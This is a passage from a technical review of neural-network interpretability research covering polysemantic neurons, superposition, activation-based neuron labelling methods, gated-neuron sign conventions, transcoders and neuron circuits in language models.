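Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on MLP neurons in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When the loss was the squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled them all about equally well, although the outputs were roughly a fifth too small. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The researchers then moved one feature's activation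 pattern onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce polysemantic neurons because there are fewer neurons than sparse features, but in this experiment it also required a suitable loss.

There is evidence that representations of separate things add up in networks trained on real data. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision transformer a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activation vectors for the first two pictures approximately summed to the vector for the third. In ten such examples, the activations showed significant additivity, but the raw pixels did not. In word embeddings, according to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of several components, the largest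 of which lie close to words for clothing and for competition records. Both results support the additivity that superposition assumes, but a layer with a separate dimension for every feature could also produce them.

### Other routes to a polysemantic unit

Rotation can make units polysemantic without any overlap between feature directions, as the 45-degree example from Shi and colleagues showed. This arrangement can be useful, for example when a network multiplies two features, x and y. Since x·y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, a layer can approximate the product with some units that take x + y as input and others that take x − y. All of these units respond to both features, even though there are enough units to represent each feature separately.

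Chance is another possible cause. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature, which they called incidental polysemanticity. A network's random initial weights may favour the same neuron for two features. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can then strengthen the overlap. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. In a network that reads its features like the toy model, two features that share a neuron with opposite signs again form the pair f₁ − f₂. If they rarely occur together, the loss puts little pressure on the network to separate them, even if many neurons are unused.

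Some units have a single meaning that researchers mistake for several. A unit that responds to an interaction, such as "my disc" in OthelloGPT, looks inconsistent to someone who is looking for black or white discs. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied a more ordinary case, in which a neuron responds to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside. They compared pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses with pairs that expressed the same meaning in different words. In all nine language models they tested, MLP activations were more similar when the sentences shared a word. In GPT-2, 67% of the neurons that fired most reliably for a particular word responded almost equally to both of its senses. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that these neurons represent the word's form and should not count as evidence of superposition.

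It is less clear how many apparently polysemantic neurons this explains. In the study's set of ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. But the corrected score reclassified only about 10% of those neurons on average across GPT-2's layers. The study describes this as a conservative lower bound, since the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. Word forms also cannot explain an image neuron that responds to faces and cars.

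Finally, a unit may be one digit in a code. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses several ways to represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a layer could use 16 units, one for each coloured shape, or eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape. In the eight-unit code, the "red" unit responds to red circles, red squares and other red shapes, which seem varied only if we expect a unit to represent a whole object. Four units are enough if each object has its own pattern of on and off, but each unit is then on for eight of the 16 objects, and those eight may have nothing in common.

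Olah treats the four-unit code as an extreme form of superposition, with 16 object features that occur one at a time. Counting the four digits as the features instead gives four features in four units, and no superposition. Four on-off units have 16 patterns, so they can represent at most four yes-or-no features that combine freely. Superposition therefore depends on most combinations of features being rare.

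### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not require:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | One readout recovers more features than the layer has units |
| Rotation | The feature directions are orthogonal, and one rotation gives each feature its own unit |
| Incidental sharing | Features share units although the layer has room for all of them |
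| Interaction | The pre-activation for two features together differs from the sum of their separate effects |
| Shared word form | The unit responds alike to two senses of a word but not to synonyms |

Some simpler experiments would not show whether superposition or chance makes features share a unit. Widening a layer should reduce superposition, but it also makes chance collisions less likely. With 10,000 neurons, the earlier example would have about half a shared pair on average instead of five. Retraining from different random weights could change which features share a unit under either explanation. Success with a sparse autoencoder or a similar method does not show that a layer has too few dimensions for its features, because such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

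Counting features is more informative, but it requires a list of them, which researchers have for toy models but not for trained ones. A probe can also succeed on features that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues cite a result that suitable random one-layer networks make every "A and B" combination of their inputs readable without any training. A convincing count would have to test whether later layers use each feature and exclude those they don't. Several of the explanations could be true of the same network, or even of the same unit. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

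## Labels drawn from a unit's strongest activations

To find out whether a trained unit adds its features together, researchers need a list of the features it responds to. They usually start by collecting the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and describing what those inputs have in common. This can produce a good label for a unit with one meaning. If a unit has several meanings, its strongest activations may all come from one of them, and the label will omit the rest.

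### How researchers label units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this labelling for image networks in *Network Dissection*. They used Broden, a collection of images with annotations for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations and treated those locations as the unit's region. They then compared this region with the annotated area for each concept using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area in both divided by the area in either. The concept with the highest IoU became the label, even if the unit also matched others.

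The usual cut-off for calling a unit a detector is an IoU above 0.04, according to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). The cut-off is low partly because the concept's area and the unit's region can differ greatly in size. If a concept covers 10% of the images and the unit's region covers 0.5%, their IoU can be at most 0.05. But if each covers 0.5%, a unit can pass with only about 8% of its region on the concept.

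Later methods replaced the fixed list of annotations with free text or a large vocabulary. MILAN generated a description of the 15 images that activated a unit most, and CLIP-Dissect matched concepts to the top 100. For language models, Bills and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 five text excerpts that strongly activated a unit and asked it what they had in common.

Bills and colleagues also introduced simulation scoring, in which a model receives a label and some new text, and predicts the unit's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method can test the whole range of a unit's behaviour, but the test set is often small and weighted towards strong activations. For instance, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used eight top-activating excerpts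 to write each label, then four top-activating excerpts and four random ones to test it.

### Why good scores can mislead

Checking a label only against a unit's strongest activations favours labels that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets. Their six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate the unit. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit:

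| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A person who sees only the activating images can measure recall, the share of those images that fit the label. If they all show pets, "animal" gets the same perfect score as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures by randomly deleting or adding concept labels and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including IoU and correlation over all inputs. Correlation over a mixture of top and random examples failed.

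Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already found such errors in GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They tested each label on sentences containing words that fitted it and on sentences containing other words that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday" in the test sentences, and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

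The simulation scores did not reflect these errors because the scores were computed from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. Huang and colleagues deliberately included such cases. They also counted any activation above zero as a response, which is a strict test for labels written from strong activations.

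They then applied a version of the test for whether the model uses a neuron. For a neuron labelled "years", for example, they could ask the model for the year after 2023 but replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron alone carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence of this effect in the neurons they tested. A neuron that shares a concept with many others could fail this test and still contribute to the answer.

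Even a clear pattern among the top examples may be weak evidence about the unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units in an early language model and each of 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for shared patterns in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the units, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets.

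The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events with dates, and in novels they described people taking out an object. Across four collections of text, units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the activation vectors are arranged. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one collection may have little in common with those in another. Annotator error may have added to the effect.

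However, their units were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state. MLP neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary, might compare better with random directions. For either kind of unit, a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence for a label unless it is compared with top examples from random directions and other datasets.

### How much of a unit's effect the top inputs carry

A label for the strongest activations might still be enough if those activations did most of the work. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each of its channels to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. (A channel is a unit applied at every location in an image, and they ranked images by its average activation.) For each image, they expressed both changes as fractions of the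 network's totals and averaged them, with the sign of the loss reversed so that positive numbers meant the unit helped. They then added up the sizes of these effects, ignoring their signs, to find the share that came from the most strongly activating images:

| Images, by activation | All layers | First layer | Last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.32% | 2.0% |
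| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

Setting a unit to zero had nearly nine times as much effect on a top-15 image as on an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. The images used for a MILAN description therefore account for about a quarter of one percent of a unit's measured effect, and those used for a CLIP-Dissect label account for about 1.5%. Setting a unit to zero also removes its ordinary background activity, so some of the effect on weakly activating images may come from losing that background rather than from anything the unit detects in them.

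### A unit as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng proposed replacing the single label with a short weighted sum, such as 3·dog + 2·cat, fitted to the whole range of activations. Their method has five steps:

1. Build a table with a row for each concept and a column for each image. Each entry is the probability that the concept is present. It comes either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, after calibration against labelled data.
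2. Record the unit's average activation on each image. Set aside 10% of the images for choosing concepts and 20% for the final test.
3. On the remaining 70%, fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from the concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
4. Try the ten concepts with the highest weights, and keep the one that most improves the prediction. Repeat until no addition raises the correlation by more than 0.02, or until the explanation has ten concepts.
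5. Refit the weights for the chosen concepts without the penalty.

The researchers then simulated each unit with a different SigLIP model. The model estimated how likely each concept was to appear in the test images, and the researchers compared the weighted sum of these estimates with the unit's actual activation.

The longer description of unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 includes 2.78·snowmobile, 2.60·ski and 1.97·sled, the concepts that dominate the unit's highest activations. It also captures dog-like animals, which appear in many of the images at lower activations and which earlier methods missed. Oikarinen and Weng treat the snow concepts and the dogs as two distinct roles, although sled dogs might connect them. A weighted sum can represent both by giving snow concepts larger weights than dogs. But a moderate activation remains ambiguous, because it could come from a clear picture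 of a dog or weak evidence of skis.

This method applies the additivity test to individual units. The explanations are short, averaging 4.7 concepts for these units with SigLIP, and the researchers scored them on images not used for fitting, so a high score would have been informative. The average correlation in ResNet-50's last block was 0.38, about twice the 0.19 of CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is about 14% for a unit with the average score.

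The average correlation was 0.50 for a VGG-16 network trained on small images and 0.22 for a large vision transformer. In the final block of a smaller vision transformer, it was 0.35 for MLP neurons but only 0.15 for residual stream coordinates. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for a few MLP neurons, so a short sum can describe some units very well.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested the explanations inside the network. They replaced a unit's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the loss changed on each image. A score of 0 means the simulation did no better than always using the unit's average activation, and 1 means it preserved the loss perfectly. The weighted sums scored 0.073, more than three times the score of any earlier method, but the explanations still reproduced little of what the units contribute to the output.

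These low scores don't show that the units are non-additive. The list of 8,438 candidate concepts may lack the right ones, and the simulator may misidentify which concepts are present. When Oikarinen and Weng switched to a weaker simulator from another family, the average correlation in ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. They suspect that much of the difficulty arises because the units may have no simple explanation. Interactions between concepts could also contribute, but the experiment did not include terms for them.

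The method is also poorly suited to finding concepts that lower a unit's activation. Step 4 starts with the highest weights, so a concept with a negative weight ranks below every concept with a weight of zero. For a unit whose activation rises for questions and falls for French, the search would probably find "question" and miss "French".

Human ratings have since supported fitting labels to a unit's whole range of activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), raters judged whether labels fitted images from across that range. Rating every image would have cost about $600 per label, so the researchers reduced the cost to $0.72 by focusing on the images likely to most affect the correlation between ratings and activations. They compared five methods on 200 units from two image networks. Linear Explanations, which came from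 the same research group and was limited to one concept per unit, had the highest average correlation at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. Two newer methods that use large language models scored about 0.12, which the researchers attribute partly to overly specific descriptions of the strongest activations. Rating errors probably lowered all the scores.

### Separate labels for separate ranges

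Another approach divides a unit's activations into intervals and labels each one. Clustered Compositional Explanations (2023) used five intervals with up to three concepts in each. In an automated comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, these 15-concept descriptions reached a correlation of 0.15 in ResNet-50, compared with 0.29 for weighted sums of about four class labels. The lower score may not be due to the intervals, because the method used Broden's vocabulary, which lacks many of the animal species the network had learned to classify.

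Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, started from concepts and found an interval of activations for each one. They studied hidden-state coordinates in language models, using texts sorted into classes such as sports news and business news. For each unit and class, they calculated the mean activation and assigned the class the interval within 2.5 standard deviations of that mean. Since these coordinates can be negative, an interval can lie below zero.

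The activations for each class roughly followed a bell curve. Overlap between classes was limited mainly in the most strongly activating units, and was greater in other units and in early layers. The intervals are so wide that two classes with the same spread have separate intervals only when their means are more than five standard deviations apart. With means two standard deviations apart, about 69% of the second class falls inside the first class's interval. An activation within a class's interval is therefore consistent with that class but is not enough to show that the input belongs to it.

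The intervals can still help to target an intervention. Haider and colleagues tried to remove one class from a model's predictions by setting many units to zero, either on every input or only when their activation fell in that class's interval. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories:

| Model | Target class, all inputs | Target class, interval only | Other classes, all inputs | Other classes, interval only |
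|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, the intervals removed the target class with little damage to the others. In Llama, they reduced the damage, but accuracy on the other classes still fell by two thirds from a perfect baseline. Neither method had much effect on BERT's accuracy.

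Intervals and a weighted sum can both describe the same unit. If a unit adds its features and the classes have different weights, each class will have a different average activation and so its own interval. As with features that seldom occur together, texts that belong to only one class cannot show whether the unit adds two classes, or whether the interval for one class shifts when the other is present.

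### Weak and negative activations in recent work

Much of the labelling work from 2025 and 2026 still begins with strong activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) gives a unit several descriptions instead of one. According to Haider and colleagues, it does this by grouping the unit's top-activating inputs, so it can still miss a meaning that produces only moderate activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks each proposed concept, but it draws the proposals from images with consistently high activations. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a single sentence from at most five top examples.

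*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for the concept that most strongly activates a unit. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures guides the next proposal. For ResNet-50, the resulting labels scored 0.97 out of 1 on a test of whether the unit responds more to pictures of the concept than to control images. Across ordinary images, however, the correlation between the unit's activation and the label was only about 0.08. A label can therefore name something that strongly activates a unit but predict very little of the unit's activation on ordinary images. The 0.08 is not comparable with the 0.38 for Linear Explanations, because the two studies measured the presence of a concept differently.

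Some recent methods cover more of the range. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for a neuron's meanings in its weights, without first choosing top-activating inputs. They convert the weights into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then rotate the weight vector until a few tokens have extreme scores and most score near the average. A penalty keeps the result close to the original vector. They then hide the extreme tokens and repeat the search, up to 50 times, to find other directions that contribute to the neuron.

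In two language models, these directions scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on coverage of the neuron's activation range, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for directions from sparse autoencoders and 0.20 for chance. Descriptions that combined a neuron's directions also won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as descriptions based on activations. For the input side of gated neurons, however, Avrahamy and colleagues analysed only the gate's weights, partly because the gate's output is mostly positive. The sign of the neuron's activation therefore depends mainly on the other sum, which they left out of these experiments.

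Researchers can collect the examples that produce a unit's most negative activations as well as its most positive ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines neurons that help a language model choose between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". Neuron 11158 in layer 30 activates most positively on the English pronoun "it" and most negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A label based only on the positive examples would omit the Russian words.

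## What the sign of a unit's activation means

Neuron 11158 can respond strongly to English "it" at one end of its range and to Russian words at the other because it is a gated neuron. An ordinary GELU neuron's activation never falls more than about 0.17 below zero, but a gated neuron's activation can be large in either direction. A large negative activation has as much effect on the layer's output as a large positive one.

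### Four sign combinations

A gated neuron's two weighted sums, g and u, come from a gate vector and an up vector that read the residual stream x:

g = w_gate·x
u = w_up·x
a = SiLU(g)·u

The layer then adds a·w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is the neuron's output vector. (Gemma models use GELU instead of SiLU, which changes little here.) The pre-activation is g, so a negative pre-activation means that g is below zero, while a negative activation means that a is below zero:

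| Pre-activation g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.93 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | 3.93 | −7.86 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

A large negative activation normally requires a positive pre-activation. When the pre-activation is negative, the activation can have either sign, but its size is at most 0.28 times the size of u. In an ordinary GELU neuron, a negative pre-activation always gives a negative activation.

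The sign of a gated neuron's activation is a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, because the activation a and the output vector w_out both change sign. An equivalent model could have "it" at the negative end of neuron 11158 and the Russian words at the positive end. A negative activation therefore doesn't indicate absence or inhibition any more than a positive one does. The sign of the pre-activation is not arbitrary, because reversing the gate vector would make the neuron respond to different inputs.

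### Two preferred inputs

When g is 4 or more, SiLU(g) is within 2% of g, so the activation is close to a simple product:

a ≈ g·u = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]/4

The sum g + u measures how far the input points along gate plus up, and g − u measures how far it points along gate minus up. Suppose that the two weight vectors are at right angles and have length 1. The table compares inputs of the same length, about 5.66, in different directions:

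| Direction of the input | g | u | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate plus up | 4 | 4 | 15.7 |
| Gate minus up | 4 | −4 | −15.7 |
| Gate only | 5.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Up minus gate | −4 | 4 | −0.29 |
| Minus gate minus up | −4 | −4 | 0.29 |

A pure product would respond equally strongly in four input directions. SiLU almost removes the response in the two directions with a negative pre-activation, leaving one preferred input direction for each sign of the activation.

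If the weight vectors have different lengths, the same result holds after scaling each to length 1. If they are not at right angles, responses of one sign can be stronger than those of the other. If the cosine of the angle between them is c, the strongest positive and negative responses are in the ratio (1 + c) to (1 − c).

In practice, the vectors are usually nearly perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze found this in 12 models, as did Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) in the models they surveyed for *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They also report that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common, and that nearly all of these activations have a positive pre-activation. In 300 neurons from Gemma 3 4B, the average direction behind the large activations roughly matched the prediction.

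The paper's appendix gives the direction for negative activations as up minus gate, but moving along this direction brings a negative activation back towards zero. The direction comes from the gradient of a, approximately u·w_gate + g·w_up, which points towards higher values of a. The input that produces the strongest negative activation points the opposite way, along gate minus up. This doesn't affect a comparison that ignores the sign of the cosine, but a detector for negative activations built from up minus gate would select inputs that barely activate the neuron.

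Shabalin and Piotrowski also infer that the two preferred directions are nearly at right angles because the gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles. But the preferred directions are the sum and the difference of the gate and up vectors, and the dot product of that sum and difference equals the difference between the two vectors' squared lengths. Whether the preferred directions are at right angles therefore depends on whether the gate and up vectors have equal length, not on the angle between them.

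### One scale or two meanings

A unit's two preferred inputs can be opposite ends of one scale. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb is likely to come next, and whose up and output vectors both point along "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens whatever the residual stream already holds about "review", adding to that direction if the up projection u is positive and subtracting from it if u is negative. The gate controls whether the neuron passes u on, and the sign comes from u itself. Splitting the neuron into two features would give separate labels to evidence for and against the same word.

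They call this type conditional enrichment. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons had an output vector similar to one of their two reading vectors, with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. More than 80% of these were of this type, mostly in the early-middle layers. Given that threshold, many of these neurons probably write something related to what they read rather than the same thing.

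Other neurons use both reading vectors to check for one concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Two vectors at right angles can each have a cosine of 0.71 with a third vector halfway between them. If that third vector, which lies along gate plus up, represents the concept, then the concept raises both g and u. With a single reading vector, the neuron would activate positively on half of the plane. Requiring both g and u to be positive reduces this to a quarter.

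For example, both reading vectors of neuron 9766 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B respond to signs that the next word is "well", and a positive activation promotes that word. The strongest example is "Oh", in a passage that continues "Oh, well". A negative activation would mostly mean that the gate vector's response indicated "well" and the up vector's response indicated against it, and there is no reason to expect such cases to share a meaning. In many of the study's examples, activations of one sign were much larger than those of the other, and the larger ones were often easier to interpret.

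A unit's negative activations can be the interpretable ones. Neuron 10972 in layer 30 activates negatively when the model predicts other time-related words but not yet "when", and it then promotes "when". If the model does not predict those other words either, the neuron activates positively and suppresses "when" further. A label based on its positive activations would leave out the contexts in which it promotes the word.

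Neuron 9634 in layer 31 is harder to summarise. It promotes "again" when its activation is negative and suppresses the word when its activation is positive. The cosine between its reading vectors is −0.72, so for inputs of the same length, its strongest negative response should be about six times as large as its strongest positive one. It still activates positively quite often, frequently on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead". Its strong negative activations have no obvious connection with "again".

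It also produces weaker negative activations in places where "again" would be plausible, such as after "once". There the pre-activation is slightly negative and u is positive, so the small negative output of SiLU reinforces "again". Researchers have often treated SiLU and GELU as equivalent to ReLU, which would output zero here. As far as Gerstner and Schütze know, this was the first evidence that the negative outputs of SiLU can be important to how a transformer works. They examined weights and examples but did not remove the response to see what changed. They also chose neurons that they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers.

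### Neuron features in transcoders

Researchers have often studied learned dictionaries instead of neurons because they considered neurons too polysemantic to interpret. A transcoder is one such dictionary. It learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few entries at a time. Each entry, or latent, has an encoder direction that determines when it is active and a decoder direction that it adds to the output.

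Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open-source transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they were trained on. They treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. They counted a transcoder latent as a neuron feature if its encoder matched one of the neuron's two preferred directions and its decoder matched the same neuron's output vector. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

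| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

These figures come from layers two thirds of the way through each model. In four Qwen models, the share of activations was between 47% and 58% at the same depth and close to zero in early layers. The first column increases partly because each of these dictionaries has about 262,000 latents, while the number of neurons per layer triples from the smallest model to the largest.

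In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each matched neuron typically had two latents, one for each sign. This is only weak evidence that the two signs have separate meanings. A latent in these transcoders cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs at least two latents to copy a neuron that can activate strongly both positively and negatively, even if the two signs are opposite ends of one scale.

Neuron features were also more reproducible than other features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, about 9,800 of the 32,000 latents had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Widening the dictionary to a million latents raised the number of matched latents to only 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features.

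They then compared how small changes in the input affect the transcoder's output and the real layer's output. In one layer, the cosine between the two sets of effects was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for all the other latents together. Even 0.3 is low, and the comparison covers only small changes.

The share of neuron features also depends on training choices. When the researchers initialized a transcoder's encoders to neuron directions, 92% of latents ended training with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from random initialization. Both versions reached the same training loss. The share of neuron features in a dictionary therefore does not directly measure how much of the layer's computation single neurons carry out.

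### Replacing a layer with its strongest neurons

If many latents are copies of neurons, a small set of neurons might do the same job as a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the largest neuron activations at each token, usually 32 to 128 per layer. They measured reconstruction error, which is the share of the variance in the layer's output that is missing. They also measured output divergence, which is how far the model's next-token predictions move from the original ones, calculated as the KL divergence.

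The pruned neurons did badly on both measures at first. In Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the layer's output. The researchers then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, which brought the neurons' output divergence below that of the transcoders, although their reconstruction error remained substantially higher. The result held across several models. Transcoders therefore reproduce parts of the layer's output that seem to matter little for predictions. However, the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce output divergence, apparently without adjusting the transcoders in the same way, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from that training.

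The neurons' meanings were clearest at the extremes. In one test, a language model received ten excerpts that activated one feature and ten that activated another, then classified a new excerpt as belonging to one of the two. Sign-split neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range. Labels based on strong activations therefore remain a problem after splitting by sign, because each side of a neuron can still have several meanings at lower activation levels.

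A transcoder can avoid some of this ambiguity by copying only part of a neuron's range. In the Gemma 3 4B layer, neuron features were active about a third as often as the neurons they matched. Other latents combine neurons. When the same model translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22, and the transcoder's "red" latents each combined two to four neurons.

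The gap was larger for short phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single neuron or latent in the first six layers that best detected it. They checked whether the text that most strongly activated that neuron or latent contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and 0.0% for neurons.

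A single first-layer neuron could still distinguish a phrase from near misses, such as text with only one of the two words, with an average AUC of 0.891. Eight neurons together reached 0.991. AUC is the probability that an example of the phrase scores higher than a near miss, so 0.5 is chance. A neuron can therefore help detect "social security" while responding more strongly to something else.

Transcoders do not always find the phrases either. In Qwen 3 4B, neurons passed the check for 0.6% of phrases, an ordinary transcoder for 2.6%, and a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes for 21.7%. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, the neurons in those blocks passed for 20.1%. Having more neurons may make it easier for rare phrases to have their own.

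### Negative activations in circuits

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* provides evidence that some meaningful activations affect the model's behaviour, although an activation could be meaningful and have no effect. The study looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in the "has" and "have" example. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were nearly sufficient for the task. Fixing every other neuron at its average activation preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, while fixing these neurons instead removed almost all of it.

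Earlier comparisons favoured learned dictionaries partly because the comparisons used the MLP layer's output, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. A better way to estimate each neuron's contribution then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

The study also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They labelled each neuron with the sign of its activation, which was negative for 13 of them. They then sorted the 23 neurons into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label.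 For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

One of the negative activations had a large effect by itself. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 activates negatively on "is" in phrases about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values between zero and two in 50 such questions, and in most of them they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This negative activation therefore passes the test for use in these questions, but they all had a similar form, so the experiment doesn't establish what the activation does in other text.

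The circuits describe the model linearly, but only for one input at a time. To estimate contributions, the researchers write SiLU(g) as g·σ(g), treat σ(g) as a constant, and divide the credit for the product equally between g and u. On another input, σ(g), g and u all change, and so do the contributions. The researchers checked their selected neurons on the original, nonlinear model.

### Negative pre-activations and grammar

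The circuit experiments concern large activations, which nearly always come from positive pre-activations. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) tests negative pre-activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B by setting g to zero whenever it is negative. In a gated neuron, this removes small activations of both signs but leaves the large negative ones unchanged.

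They applied the change to the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance. These "Wasserstein neurons" often give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. The first control changed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The second changed the neurons whose pre-activations were closest to a normal distribution, adding more until the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, was as high as in the main experiment. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

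BLiMP and TSE are tests made of sentence pairs, and a model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Chance is 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model and test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Matched perplexity | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
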